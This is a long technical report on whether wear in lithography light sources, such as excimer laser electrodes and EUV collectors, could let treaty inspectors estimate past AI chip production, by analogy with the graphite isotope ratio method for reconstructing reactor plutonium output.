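# Wear in lithography light sources as a physical record of past chip production

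## Why past exposures matter and how chip-making light is produced

Computer chips get their circuits from lithography, in which a machine projects patterns onto silicon with pulses of ultraviolet light. The parts that make and guide this light wear with use. Mirrors lose reflectivity, for instance, and electrodes erode, so a worn part may hold evidence of how much the machine has printed. Such evidence would help inspectors check a state's declaration of how many AI chips (processors specialised for training or running AI models) it has made. The inspectors can read the factory's production records, but the factory's own staff wrote them. Inspectors of shut-down nuclear reactors don't have to rely on such records, because isotope ratios in a reactor's graphite give a direct estimate of its cumulative plutonium production, as *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) notes in a review of methods.

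An agreement on AI would probably regulate chips, so it might need a trustworthy count of them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looks to nuclear agreements for a model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare their nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the accounts on site. Baker outlines a similar account for AI chips and the machines that make them. Such declarations can be false. When North Korea first accepted comprehensive safeguards, Baker notes, the IAEA found that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that states may not restrain their own AI programmes unless they can check on their rivals. One of its goals for verification is to rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.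 Governments already legislate about where chips go. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a range of export-control bills in April 2026, while the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the illegal diversion of US chips to foreign adversaries, especially China, was moving through Congress.

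Past production matters most on the day an agreement to control AI chips begins. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, surveyed eight proposals for such agreements and point out that most existing chips would come under control through declarations at entry. Inspectors would then look for undeclared chips, and to know how many there might be, they would need to know how many had been made in total. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. They expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. If a state had secretly made half a million more, that ceiling would be half a million too low. Searching for data centres is a poor substitute for knowing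 the total, because satellites reliably find those with the capacity of about 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) or more, but detection gets much harder below that size.

Existing proposals take their production figures from documents or real-time monitoring. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rely mainly on chip makers' and distributors' sales records from the previous few years, and international inspectors could check samples of these. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose inspecting and continuously monitoring chip factories, known as fabs, with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. Baker considers a state that reports its chip-making machines truthfully but understates their output, and suggests putting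 instruments on the machines or their power systems, checking the fab's purchases of materials, and continuously monitoring its gates. Resident inspection has a precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which brought Soviet inspectors to a Hercules plant in Utah (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). But instruments and gate monitors record only what happens after someone installs them. Checks on purchases can cover earlier production, but they also rely on documents.

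The documents can also be protected. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates almost all advanced processors, should publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its archive of chip identifiers. Any later change to the archive would then be detectable, even one made by an insider with database access, but the fingerprint would not expose records that were false from the start. Cankaya calls that possibility somewhat contrived, since TSMC would have had to leave chips off the books before governments had much reason to want that, and without outsiders or whistleblowers noticing. That seems right for TSMC, but it is less convincing for a state that controls its own fabs and has had years of warning that a treaty may come.

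### How a scanner prints a wafer

A chip starts as a small area of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon typically 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the cycle that builds up the circuits. The fab deposits a film on the wafer and covers it with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. Light then transfers a pattern to the resist from a mask, which works like a stencil. Developing the resist opens gaps in it, etching removes the film under the gaps, and the fab washes away the remaining resist, leaving one patterned layer. The fab repeats the cycle for each new layer, first to form the transistors and then to wire them together. The whole process takes hundreds of steps.

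The scanner, the machine that exposes the resist, projects the pattern onto one rectangle, or field, at a time until it has covered the wafer. The largest field on the TWINSCAN NXE:3600D, which the Dutch manufacturer ASML sells for the 5 and 3 nm generations of chips, measures 26 by 33 mm. By area, a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 82 whole fields of that size, but fewer fit because the wafer is round.

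A wafer pass is one exposure of a whole wafer for one layer. A finished wafer needs many passes, at least one for each patterned layer. To fit in finer detail, chip makers have used double and quadruple patterning, which can split a dense pattern between several exposures, so some layers need more than one pass.

Resist responds to the total light energy that reaches it. The energy it needs per unit area is the dose, measured in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²); ASML states the speed of the NXE:3600D for a dose of 30 mJ/cm². The light arrives in pulses, and the number needed to expose each field of each layer depends on the dose, the energy of each pulse and the losses in the optics. With the same resist and the same optics, twice as many wafer passes take twice as many pulses. Estimating the number of wafers from the number of pulses is less certain, because a scanner also exposes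 test wafers, fires pulses for calibration, and reprints wafers whose resist the fab has stripped after a mistake.

### Two ways of making the light

The light source is the unit that supplies the pulses. Advanced fabs use two kinds, one for deep ultraviolet light (DUV), here mainly at a wavelength of 193 nm, and one for extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nm. EUV's shorter wavelength prints finer detail, but ASML describes its EUV scanners as complementary to its 193 nm machines, so the wafer for an advanced chip will normally pass through both.

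The DUV source is an excimer laser, a type of pulsed gas laser. Its discharge chamber contains a pressurized gas mixture and two long electrodes that face each other. A high-voltage discharge between the electrodes makes argon and fluorine atoms form short-lived molecules, which give off light at 193 nm as they fall apart. A fan moves fresh gas between the electrodes before the next pulse, and the laser fires thousands of times a second. Optics around the chamber shape the light into a beam with a very narrow range of wavelengths, which then enters the scanner and passes through a long series of lenses to the wafer. In 2017 these lasers ran at about 90 W, enough for 200 wafers an hour, according to *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017).

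Glass absorbs light at 13.5 nm, and so does air, which is why an EUV scanner works with mirrors in a vacuum. Its source is also more elaborate. Fomenkov and colleagues, who developed these sources at Cymer and its parent company ASML, describe the sequence:

1. A droplet generator ejects droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres wide, into a vacuum vessel at a rate of about 50,000 a second.
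2. A carbon dioxide laser, usually on the floor below, fires a first pulse that spreads the droplet into a larger target.
3. The main laser pulse turns the tin into a plasma, which radiates EUV light.
4. The collector, a large curved mirror with a hole in the middle for the laser beam, gathers this light and focuses it through a small opening into the scanner.

Very little of the energy reaches the wafer. More than 20 kW of laser power yields about 200 W of light at the opening, and each mirror beyond it reflects less than 70 per cent of the light it receives. After ten reflections, about 2 per cent of the light from the opening is left. Later sources are more powerful, but the layout is the same.

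The source controller can switch the pulses on while the scanner exposes a field and off while it moves to the next, so the pulses come in bursts that match the exposures. At 50,000 pulses a second, a source fires a billion pulses in less than six hours of continuous operation.

### Parts that stay and parts that go

Service engineers replace some of these components on a schedule, while others normally remain in the scanner for its working life.

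| Part | Where it sits | What it does | Normal service life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge chamber | Excimer laser | Holds the gas and electrodes that make each pulse | Consumable |
| Collector | EUV source | Gathers light from the tin plasma | Consumable |
| Droplet generator | EUV source | Supplies the molten tin | Consumable |
| Projection lenses | DUV scanner | Focus the pattern on the wafer | Stay in the scanner |
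| Projection mirrors | EUV scanner | Focus the pattern on the wafer | Stay in the scanner |

Nuclear inspectors have good reason to prefer evidence from parts that stay in a facility. Methods for reconstructing a reactor's history have so far concentrated on samples from permanent structures such as graphite or pressure tubes, according to *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024). For uranium enrichment plants, the original proposal was to measure isotope ratios in the waste, but *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) points out that an operator could easily defeat this by hiding the waste containers. The paper instead examines radiation damage in PTFE, a plastic, and reports that the damage is measurable at the doses expected in enrichment equipment after it has produced material for a single weapon. This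 is perhaps the nuclear method most similar to reading wear in a chip-making machine, since the evidence is damage to a material inside the equipment.

A consumable part in a lithography machine changes a good deal in use, which should make the change easier to measure, but its history goes back only to the last replacement, and an operator could swap it before an inspection. Fomenkov and colleagues mention an early target of 30,000 hours for the most critical components of an EUV source, notably the collector. Even a collector that met this target would cover less than three and a half years of continuous running. A lens or mirror inside the scanner could in principle cover the machine's whole life, but its makers designed it to change as little as possible because any change spoils the image.

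### The question and its standing

A wear record is a lasting physical change in a component from which an inspector might infer the component's past use. The question is whether an inspector could use such records to estimate a machine's total exposures when its logs are missing or untrusted. The inspector would have the scanner, its light source and any reference data the manufacturer could supply, and the estimate would have to be accurate enough to expose a false declaration.

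The question concerns machines that the inspectors know about. Finding hidden ones is a separate task, and probably an easier one for EUV. The draft treaty article *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, published by If Anyone Builds It, notes that ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners. Ordinary fabs also keep plenty of logs. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a forum post on how fabs handle data, describes machine histories that combine sensor signals, alarms and maintenance notes. An inspector who could rely on these would have little need to measure wear. The wear record is useful if the operator has deleted or altered the history, for example by falsifying a pulse counter.

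Searches found no published proposal to use lithography wear in this way and no test of the idea, though either may exist. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which three include fab inspections and six include some tracking of chip production, but their tables have no category for inferring past output from the condition of the tools. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 nuclear safeguards tools. The three it treats at length are a database of open sources, voluntary reporting and itemised inventories, all of which depend on what somebody has published or declared. Baker saw no obvious AI counterpart to environmental sampling, in which inspectors detect enrichment from the stray uranium particles it scatters. The comparison of lithography parts with reactor graphite is therefore original, and much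 of the evidence for it comes from engineers who were trying to make the parts last longer.

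## How reactor graphite records plutonium production

Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, argues that "all records can be falsified", including those of a plutonium reactor. Inventing a consistent operating history is hard, but people who know the plant well could do it, and they could alter computer files without leaving a trace. For example, a state that had secretly separated a small but significant amount of plutonium could write a history that explained the reactor's present condition without any refueling, and then hide the spent fuel. Genuine records can also be wrong. Fetter expects most declarations to be honest and most records to support them. Physical evidence is for cases where the records leave doubts or add to them.

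A plant's design doesn't establish how much plutonium it produced, since the same plant could have run in many different ways. Wood, Reid and colleagues point out in *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (2002) that American and Russian plutonium reactors typically ended up running at several times their original design power. Estimates of Russian production therefore varied widely. In 1995 the Russian researcher Anatoli Diakov presented figures of 125 tonnes and, a few weeks later, 150 tonnes. The difference was more than the combined weapons-grade plutonium holdings of Britain, France and Israel.

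An inspector can still learn a lot from good records. In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) began to reconstruct the history of JEEP II, a small Norwegian research reactor, from its logs. They identified six shutdowns on one day in 2010 by comparing water temperatures from a paper chart with radiation readings from a digital file. The two instruments measure different things, so a forger would have to alter both records consistently. If reasonable doubts about authenticity persisted, Reistad and colleagues expect inspectors might go back to physical samples. They also wonder why a state would bother to forge records when it could claim to have lost them.

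### From trace impurities to a plutonium total

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons released by the fission of other uranium atoms. In a graphite-moderated reactor, the fuel rods sit in channels, up to 2,000 per core, that run through a large stack of graphite blocks. The graphite is the moderator, which slows the neutrons down. The operator replaces the fuel often, but the graphite normally stays for the reactor's whole life, and neutrons pass through it whenever the reactor runs. The cumulative fluence is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre of graphite over that life. It rises in proportion to the number of fissions in the nearby fuel, so it gives a measure of the plutonium made there.

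Even very pure reactor graphite contains a few parts per million of impurities such as boron, calcium and titanium. When an atom of one of these elements absorbs a neutron, it becomes a different isotope (a form of the element with a different number of neutrons) or a different element. Fetter proposed measuring the long-lived radioactive products of these reactions, with calcium-41 and nickel-59 as the best candidates in graphite. However, the amount of calcium-41 depends on how much calcium the graphite contained as well as on the fluence. Samples of the graphite used at Hanford, the main American plutonium site, contained between 0.13 and 210 parts per million of calcium.

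In the 1990s, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, developed the graphite isotope ratio method to get around this problem. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer* (Gesh, 2004) explains the principle. The analyst measures the ratio of two isotopes of the same element in the graphite. Before the reactor started, this ratio had its known natural value, however much of the element the graphite contained. The analyst can therefore work out the fluence from the change in the ratio without knowing the element's original concentration.

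A machine cuts a plug of graphite about 1 cm wide and 2 cm long from the wall of a fuel channel, and the crew records exactly where it came from. The laboratory cleans the plug thoroughly, because leaking fuel can leave uranium and plutonium on the channel wall, and boron and lithium are everywhere in the environment. A mass spectrometer then measures the isotopes.

To estimate plutonium production from the ratio, the analyst builds a computer model of one fuel channel and the graphite around it, and calculates how the ratio changes as the fuel makes plutonium. The resulting curve gives the grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel for each value of the ratio. Gesh shows such curves for BEPO, an early British reactor. The boron and uranium ratios in one sample both gave about 0.16 grams per centimetre.

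Nobody can sample every channel at every height, so the analyst has to calculate the total from a limited number of these local estimates. The analyst uses regression to fit a smooth three-dimensional map of plutonium production to the sampled points, giving the most weight to the most certain ones, and then adds up the map over the whole core. This works well in graphite because neutrons travel a long way between collisions, so the fluence changes gradually from place to place. Heasler, Burr and colleagues (2006), in *Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium (Pu) produced*, improve the fit by combining general mathematical functions with the shape a computer model predicts for the particular reactor.

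### A worked example with boron

Boron has two natural isotopes. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily and disappears as it does so, while boron-11 hardly reacts. Let N be the number of boron-10 atoms, φ the flux (neutrons per square centimetre per second) and σ the cross-section, which is the effective target area that each atom presents to a neutron. The atoms then disappear at the rate

dN/dt = −σφN

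and after a cumulative fluence Φ the fraction that remains is

N/N₀ = exp(−σΦ).

Because the amount of boron-11 stays constant, the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 falls by the same fraction. If R₀ is the natural ratio and R the measured one, then

Φ = ln(R₀/R) / σ.

Gesh applies this to a sample from the part of BEPO with the highest fluence. The natural ratio is 0.248, the measured ratio was 0.0261, and σ is about 2.83 × 10⁻²¹ cm². The ratio has fallen by a factor of 9.5, whose natural logarithm is 2.25. Dividing that logarithm by σ gives a fluence of about 8 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre. The published peak value for BEPO is 1 × 10²¹, so this hand calculation is about 20 per cent low. Gesh presents it only as an illustration and relies on the computer model for accurate work.

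The same formula shows that boron is useful only within a range of fluences. In the BEPO sample, an error of 1 per cent in the measured ratio would change the calculated fluence by less than half a per cent. At a fluence of 10¹⁸, however, the ratio would have changed by only 0.3 per cent, which is no more than a typical measurement error. At 10²², which Fetter gives as the lower end for a production reactor that has run for 40 years at half capacity, about one boron-10 atom in two trillion would be left. Inspectors therefore use boron for low fluences and titanium, which reacts far less readily, for high ones.

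### The Trawsfynydd test and the size of the error

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested the method at full scale between 1995 and 1997 on Unit II at Trawsfynydd, a commercial graphite reactor in Wales that was about to be dismantled. The operator, Nuclear Electric, supplied the reactor's design and operating history but withheld its plutonium figure. The official summary of the laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* confirms that the analysts worked without it. They measured titanium ratios in samples from 90 places in the core and estimated 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) gives the operator's figure as 3.633 tonnes.

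This is a strong result, but the closeness of the two figures was probably lucky. The 2002 paper gives the difference as no more than 0.3 per cent. If the standard error was 5.2 per cent, an estimate would come that close only about one time in twenty. The operator's figure also has some error, since it came from reprocessing records, and Fetter reckons that such figures are usually accurate to within several per cent. The test does show that the estimate agreed with the declaration within its stated uncertainty. However, the operator was cooperative and the analysts had no reason to doubt the history it gave them, which would not be true for an inspector who suspects a false declaration.

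Published errors for the method have fallen over the years, mostly because the later figures assume better knowledge of the reactor.

| Source | Case | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fetter, 1993 | Early judgement, with design and operating records available | about 10% |
| Wood and colleagues, 2002 | About 30 samples, very little known about operation | 7% |
| Wood and colleagues, 2002 | Trawsfynydd, 90 samples | 5.2% |
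| Wood and colleagues, 2002 | Production reactor, realistic knowledge of operation | 2.55% |
| Wood and colleagues, 2014 | Well-characterised graphite reactor | below 2% |

The figure of below 2 per cent looks like a best case. The 2014 paper supports it by citing the Trawsfynydd report, which stated an error of 5.2 per cent. For Russian reactors, the paper uses 2.55 per cent. It then combines this with a 2 per cent error for plutonium lost in reprocessing, the chemical step that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, which brings the error to about 3.2 per cent. Graphite measurements cannot reduce the reprocessing error, because those losses happen after the fuel leaves the reactor. A wafer estimate would have to allow for similar losses between exposure and finished chips.

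Jung and Göttsche (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Plutonium Production Estimates Based on the Isotope Ratio Method*, object that earlier studies left out some sources of error. They simulated two reactor types, with two sets of assumptions for each. In each simulation they repeatedly drew values for the uncertain quantities from a plausible range and calculated the plutonium, then took the interval that contained 95 per cent of the results. Relative uncertainties ranged from 3.4 to 10 per cent. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, which are standard errors. A standard error of 5.2 per cent corresponds to a 95 per cent interval of about 10 per cent either way.

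Burnup, the energy that each kilogram of fuel releases before the operator removes it, affected the plutonium estimate most in two of Jung and Göttsche's four cases. Fuel that stays in the reactor longer also consumes some of the plutonium it has made, so the same fluence can correspond to different amounts of plutonium. For North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, assuming a boron ratio of 0.04, they estimated that the reactor had made 57 to 62 kg of plutonium if burnup lay between 0.3 and 0.5 megawatt-days per kilogram. If inspectors knew only that burnup lay between 0.2 and 1.3, the interval widened to 51 to 62 kg, increasing the spread from roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium to three. Uncertainty about the cross-sections also affected the estimates, while the reactor's power made almost no difference. The simulations left out other sources of error and covered one fuel channel rather than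 a whole core, so a full analysis could well give wider intervals.

Inspectors therefore still want records even when they have samples. Knowing how the reactor ran accounts for most of the gap between 7 and 2.55 per cent in the 2002 paper. Combining estimates from several reactors also reduces the error. Wood and colleagues calculate that 13 independent reactor estimates, each with an error of 5 per cent, would give a national total with an error of about 1.4 per cent. They concede that the errors would not be wholly independent, since the reactors have similar designs and the laboratories would use similar methods. The same caution would apply to a fab with dozens of identical scanners.

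Wood and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet formally implemented the method, though they considered isotope ratios the only nuclear archaeology technique mature enough for use in a treaty soon.

### Tritium and radiation damage

Even a perfect measurement of fluence cannot show what the neutrons made. A reactor can use its spare neutrons to turn uranium-238 into plutonium or lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen also used in nuclear weapons. Fetter considers it virtually impossible to tell the two apart from the fluence. An inspector can check only that the declared amounts of plutonium and tritium together are consistent with the total fluence. The problem arises mainly in reactors moderated by heavy water, which the United States used for both products. Jung and Göttsche mention later work suggesting that a variant of the isotope method can distinguish plutonium production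 from tritium production to some extent, but they do not analyze the problem themselves. Lithography has a similar problem, since a scanner uses the same light to print AI chips and phone processors.

A more serious difficulty for lithography appears in one of Fetter's footnotes. Neutrons also damage reactor materials, for example by knocking atoms out of position. This damage increases with fluence, but Fetter says it tracks fluence less accurately than the concentration of long-lived isotopes does. The footnote gives no figures or reasons. One likely reason is that displaced atoms can move back, more easily when the material is warm, whereas an atom that has absorbed a neutron and become a stable isotope does not change back. The remaining damage therefore depends on temperature and time as well as on the number of neutrons.

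Ultraviolet light has far too little energy to turn one isotope into another. Any wear record in a lithography machine must therefore consist of damage, erosion or deposits, which Fetter did not use as evidence for reactors. The closest equivalent to irradiated graphite is probably the projection lens glass, which stays in place and changes under the light.

Researchers have some experience with this weaker kind of evidence from uranium enrichment plants. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in the centrifuges, corrodes their inner surfaces. The 2014 paper by Wood and colleagues describes attempts to use the thickness of the corroded layer to estimate how long a part had been exposed to the gas. PNNL exposed a sample to two batches of gas with different isotopic compositions and could tell the batches apart by their depth in the layer. However, the rate of corrosion is not constant, and Wood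 and colleagues warn that the layer may saturate, after which further use would add little or nothing measurable. The work was still at an early stage when they wrote.

### Six tests for a wear record

Wood and colleagues list the conditions the graphite method depends on. The graphite must contain useful impurities that stay in place, and it must last as long as the reactor. Analysts must be able to measure the isotopes accurately and must know enough reactor physics to relate fluence to plutonium. Gesh adds that the natural isotope ratio is known and that only neutrons can change it. From these conditions and Fetter's criteria for choosing isotopes, one can draw up six tests for any wear record, including one in a lithography machine. None of these works sets out the tests in this form.

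1. Permanence in place. The part must remain in the machine for the whole period in question. Moderator blocks do. Russian reactors also had replaceable graphite liners in their fuel channels, about 1 cm thick, which received only a fraction of the lifetime fluence, so an inspector would have to sample the block behind them.

2. Known starting state. The inspector must know what the part was like when new. For graphite this is the natural isotope ratio. Several Russian reactors have had leaks of cooling water into the core, which may have brought in fresh impurities with natural ratios and so, as Wood and colleagues put it, "reset the meter".

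3. Single cause. Only the activity under investigation should produce the change. Fetter rejected carbon-14 on grounds of this kind. Neutrons make it from the carbon in graphite, but they also make it from nitrogen, and the nitrogen content varies during the reactor's life. Just 8 parts per million of nitrogen yield as much carbon-14 as all the carbon-13 in the block.

4. No reversal or saturation. The change must not fade, and it must not stop while the machine is still in use. Stable isotopes don't decay. Boron does run out at high fluence, but the inspector can then switch to titanium.

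5. Calibrated link to output. There must be a tested way to convert the change into a quantity of product. Trawsfynydd supplied such a test for graphite. Uncertain burnup weakens the link, and so does possible tritium production.

6. Measurability by an outsider. An inspector must be able to take the measurement without depending on the operator's instruments or ruining the machine. Engineers took several hundred samples from Hanford and British reactors while these were still in service, with no harm to safety or operation. The samples from Trawsfynydd cost £90,500. At a shut Hanford reactor the work would have cost nearly $1 million in 1995, partly because the crew would have had to remove metal liners first.

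Gesh calls the graphite method resistant to tampering because only neutron irradiation changes the isotope ratios. That is the third test, and it explains much of the resistance, but other tests contribute too. A state that wants to hide plutonium has to make the fluence look lower than it was. Running the reactor for longer makes it look higher, and waiting does not help because the isotopes are stable. The state could take the core apart, but this would be a very large and visible job. The blocks would keep their isotope ratios, although Wood and colleagues concede that the total would be much harder to estimate if an inspector no longer knew where each block had been.

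A cleverer operator might try to add fresh boron to bring the ratio back towards its natural value. To go undetected, the added boron would have to get deep inside the blocks, match the smooth pattern of fluence across the core, and give a result that agrees with the titanium and uranium results from the same samples. The original impurities mostly sit in tiny grains of oxide, and Wood and colleagues hope that a laboratory could separate these grains from later additions before measuring.

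An operator could lie about burnup or tritium much more easily, because neither lie requires changing the graphite. The graphite method is therefore most vulnerable when inspectors estimate plutonium output from fluence, since they still rely partly on what the operator tells them. But the measured fluence limits how large the lie can be. In the Yongbyon example, an inspector who accepted any burnup in the wider range would still reject a declaration of 40 kg.

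## Discharge chambers of excimer lasers

Each time an excimer laser fires, the two electrodes in its discharge chamber lose a little metal. Over billions of pulses, the loss becomes large enough to spoil the beam. An inspector trying to learn how many times a DUV light source had fired might therefore start with its electrodes.

### What one pulse does to the electrodes

*Gas discharge laser long life electrodes*, a Cymer patent from the early 2000s by Fleurov, Cates and colleagues, describes the wear in a krypton fluoride laser. This is an older type that emits at 248 nm, but its chamber works much like that of an argon fluoride laser. The electrodes are about 50 cm long and 20 mm apart, in a gas that is mostly neon with about 1 per cent krypton and 0.1 per cent fluorine. A bank of capacitors charges to about 15,000 volts and discharges through the gas in about 30 nanoseconds. The discharge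 puts about 2.5 joules into the gas, of which only about 0.01 joules leave as laser light.

During the discharge, positive ions strike the negative electrode and knock metal atoms out of it, a process called sputtering. Some of these atoms return to the surface, but many combine with fluorine or blow away in the circulating gas. The cathode starts out negative, but about halfway through the pulse the voltage overshoots and reverses, so the other electrode, the anode, is negative for the last 15 nanoseconds or so and also loses metal. Fleurov and colleagues found that the anode erodes about four times as fast as the cathode.

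Fluorine also attacks the metal directly. On the brass anode it gradually forms an insulating layer of copper and zinc fluoride, which in some cases covers 50 to 80 per cent or more of the discharge surface near the end of the electrode's life. Current still passes through holes in the layer, each 0.05 to 0.1 mm wide. The metal under the layer hardly erodes, while the bare metal erodes faster as its area shrinks. If the bare area fell to a fifth of the surface and the total loss stayed the same, the bare metal would wear away five times as fast. The real increase is probably smaller, because some current goes through the holes, but the depth of wear at any one point clearly isn't proportional to the number of pulses.

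In *Corrosion behaviors of the copper alloy electrodes in ArF excimer laser* (2018), Guo, Ding and colleagues examined electrodes from an argon fluoride laser after a few months of operation. A cracked, yellow-green crust of fluoride, which they call the reef, covered most of the anode's discharge area. It was 10 to 15 micrometres thick and nearly half fluorine by weight. Where there was no reef, corrosion pits covered the metal, and small holes had formed inside the anode to a depth of 60 to 70 micrometres. The cathode still looked metallic, but argon ions had pitted its surface. Zinc had also moved outwards and evaporated, leaving a layer up to 10 micrometres deep with less zinc than the original brass.

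These changes are easy to see under a microscope but would be hard to convert into a pulse count. Guo and colleagues report how long the laser ran but not how many times it fired. Their laser ran at only 100 pulses a second, so even three months without a break would have produced less than 0.8 Gp. They used one set of operating conditions and say earlier work on the subject lacks quantitative experimental results.

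Fluorine keeps corroding the electrodes when the laser is off. Guo and colleagues reason that the fluoride layer thickens steadily at first and then more slowly, since fluorine and metal have to diffuse through it to react. When the laser restarts, the discharge breaks up the layer on the cathode and the reactions speed up, which rapidly uses up fluorine. They think this is why a laser that has been idle for a long time soon loses energy, even with fresh gas. A thick fluoride layer found during an inspection could therefore come from heavy use or from long idle exposure to fluorine.

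### How the wear shows while the laser runs

The operator can't see the electrodes inside the chamber, but their wear affects the light. As the electrodes erode, the discharge widens, shifts or splits, which makes the beam less uniform and the laser less efficient. *Laser apparatus and method of controlling laser apparatus* (2017), a patent on predicting electrode life, describes a sensor that measures the energy of each pulse and a controller that adjusts the voltage for the next one to keep the energy on target. A worn chamber therefore tends to need a higher voltage.

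Other factors also affect the voltage. Eroded metal forms fluoride dust with grains about 2 micrometres across, according to *Undercut Electrodes for a Gas Discharge Laser Chamber* (2023), a patent application for a new electrode shape. The dust can damage the chamber's windows when it settles on them, and can lower the discharge voltage when it circulates in the gas. Some lasers have a trap to collect the dust, but the trap also has a limited service life. Impurities in the gas matter too. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 10 parts per million of hydrogen fluoride or silicon tetrafluoride could reduce an argon fluoride laser's energy by 10 per cent.

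Gas consumption is also a poor guide to past use, mainly because designs have changed. Fleurov and colleagues describe changing the gas every three or four days, or roughly every 0.15 to 0.2 Gp for their laser. By 2009 Nikon Precision was advertising up to 2 Gp between refills for the newer XLR 640ix, which it described as a twentyfold improvement over an earlier series. To estimate past use from a fab's gas invoices, an inspector would need to know which lasers the fab had and how it had set up their gas systems.

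### Rated life since the early 2000s

Makers rate a chamber by the number of pulses it can fire before it needs replacing. Fleurov and colleagues say that the beam typically stopped meeting its specification after 5 to 10 billion pulses (Gp), and that the fab would then replace the chamber. They aimed for more than 8 Gp with their own design. By 2017 the figures were much higher. After testing with Toshiba Memory, Cymer (2017) announced that a redesigned chamber and better optics would extend the service interval of its argon fluoride lasers from 30 to 40 Gp. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018) reports that new electrodes extended chamber life from 60 to 70 Gp in the GT65A, a laser from Cymer's Japanese competitor Gigaphoton. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, since a service interval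 covers several parts and a chamber might last for more than one interval.

Neither company appears to have published a pulse rating for a chamber in 2025 or 2026. Cymer last gave a service interval in 2020, when it said that its fifth-generation chamber would let high-volume fabs run for about a year between scheduled services. Both companies have continued to change their designs, so any table relating wear to pulses would need a new entry for each design. Gigaphoton's *Evolutionary Immersion Lithography Lightsource Driving Lithography Performance* (2024) announced the GT80A, which raises the pulse rate by 12.5 per cent. A Cymer patent application published in February 2026, listed in IPqwery's *Cymer, LLC*, describes a chamber with two pairs of electrodes.

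A chamber's rating is a threshold that the maker sets in advance, not a measure of how much the chamber has been used. *Maintenance strategy control system and monitoring method for gas discharge lasers*, a patent from the 1990s, describes a laser that stores such a limit in its memory for each part with a restricted pulse life. Chambers can run past the limit or fail before it. After installing one upgrade to its chambers and optics more than 400 times within a year, Cymer said that most of the upgraded lasers were exceeding their target intervals, but it did not say by how much. Multiplying the number of chambers a fab has bought by their rating would therefore give only a rough total for its pulses. That calculation would also depend on purchase records rather than on wear, although the supplier's copy of those records might be harder for the fab to alter.

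### How much of the time the laser fires

The 2017 announcement also shows roughly how hard a busy fab works its lasers. Cymer equates 30 Gp with seven or eight months in high-volume manufacturing. Seven and a half months is about 19.7 million seconds, so the average rate is

30 × 10⁹ pulses ÷ 19.7 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1,520 pulses per second.

Cymer does not give the repetition rate in the announcement. The GT63A, a comparable laser, fires 6,000 times a second, according to Gigaphoton's *Next-Generation ArF Excimer Laser, Model GT63A*. If Cymer's lasers ran at the same rate, they were firing about 25 per cent of the time (24 to 27 per cent across the range of seven to eight months). Fleurov and colleagues give about 30 per cent as an example for a slower laser in round-the-clock production. That laser fired a burst of about 80 pulses for each section of the wafer, with a fraction of a second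 between bursts and a pause of a few seconds for each new wafer.

At a 25 per cent duty cycle, a laser adds about 4 Gp a month. Without any pauses it would add nearly 16 Gp a month and reach 30 Gp in 58 days. A chamber's installation date is therefore consistent with anything from no use to about four times the normal amount. Electrode wear would be valuable if it could narrow that range.

### Dating a used chamber from its electrodes

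To convert electrode wear into a number of pulses, an inspector would need to know how much metal the electrodes lose per Gp. Fleurov and colleagues estimate that the anode loses about 3 grams per Gp, and they calculate that 10 Gp lowers its discharge surface by about 0.5 mm.

These figures don't agree. The discharge surface has an area of about 1,500 square millimetres, and brass weighs about 8.5 grams per cubic centimetre, so a loss of 30 grams would lower the surface by about 2.4 mm, nearly five times the stated depth. The difference seems to come from errors in the patent's conversion from atoms to thickness. One of the patent's designs allows for erosion of 0.5 to 1 mm or more, so the smaller figure is probably closer to what Cymer's engineers saw. The mismatch didn't matter in a patent about electrode shapes, but an inspector who used the wrong figure to estimate the number of pulses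 would be off by a factor of nearly five.

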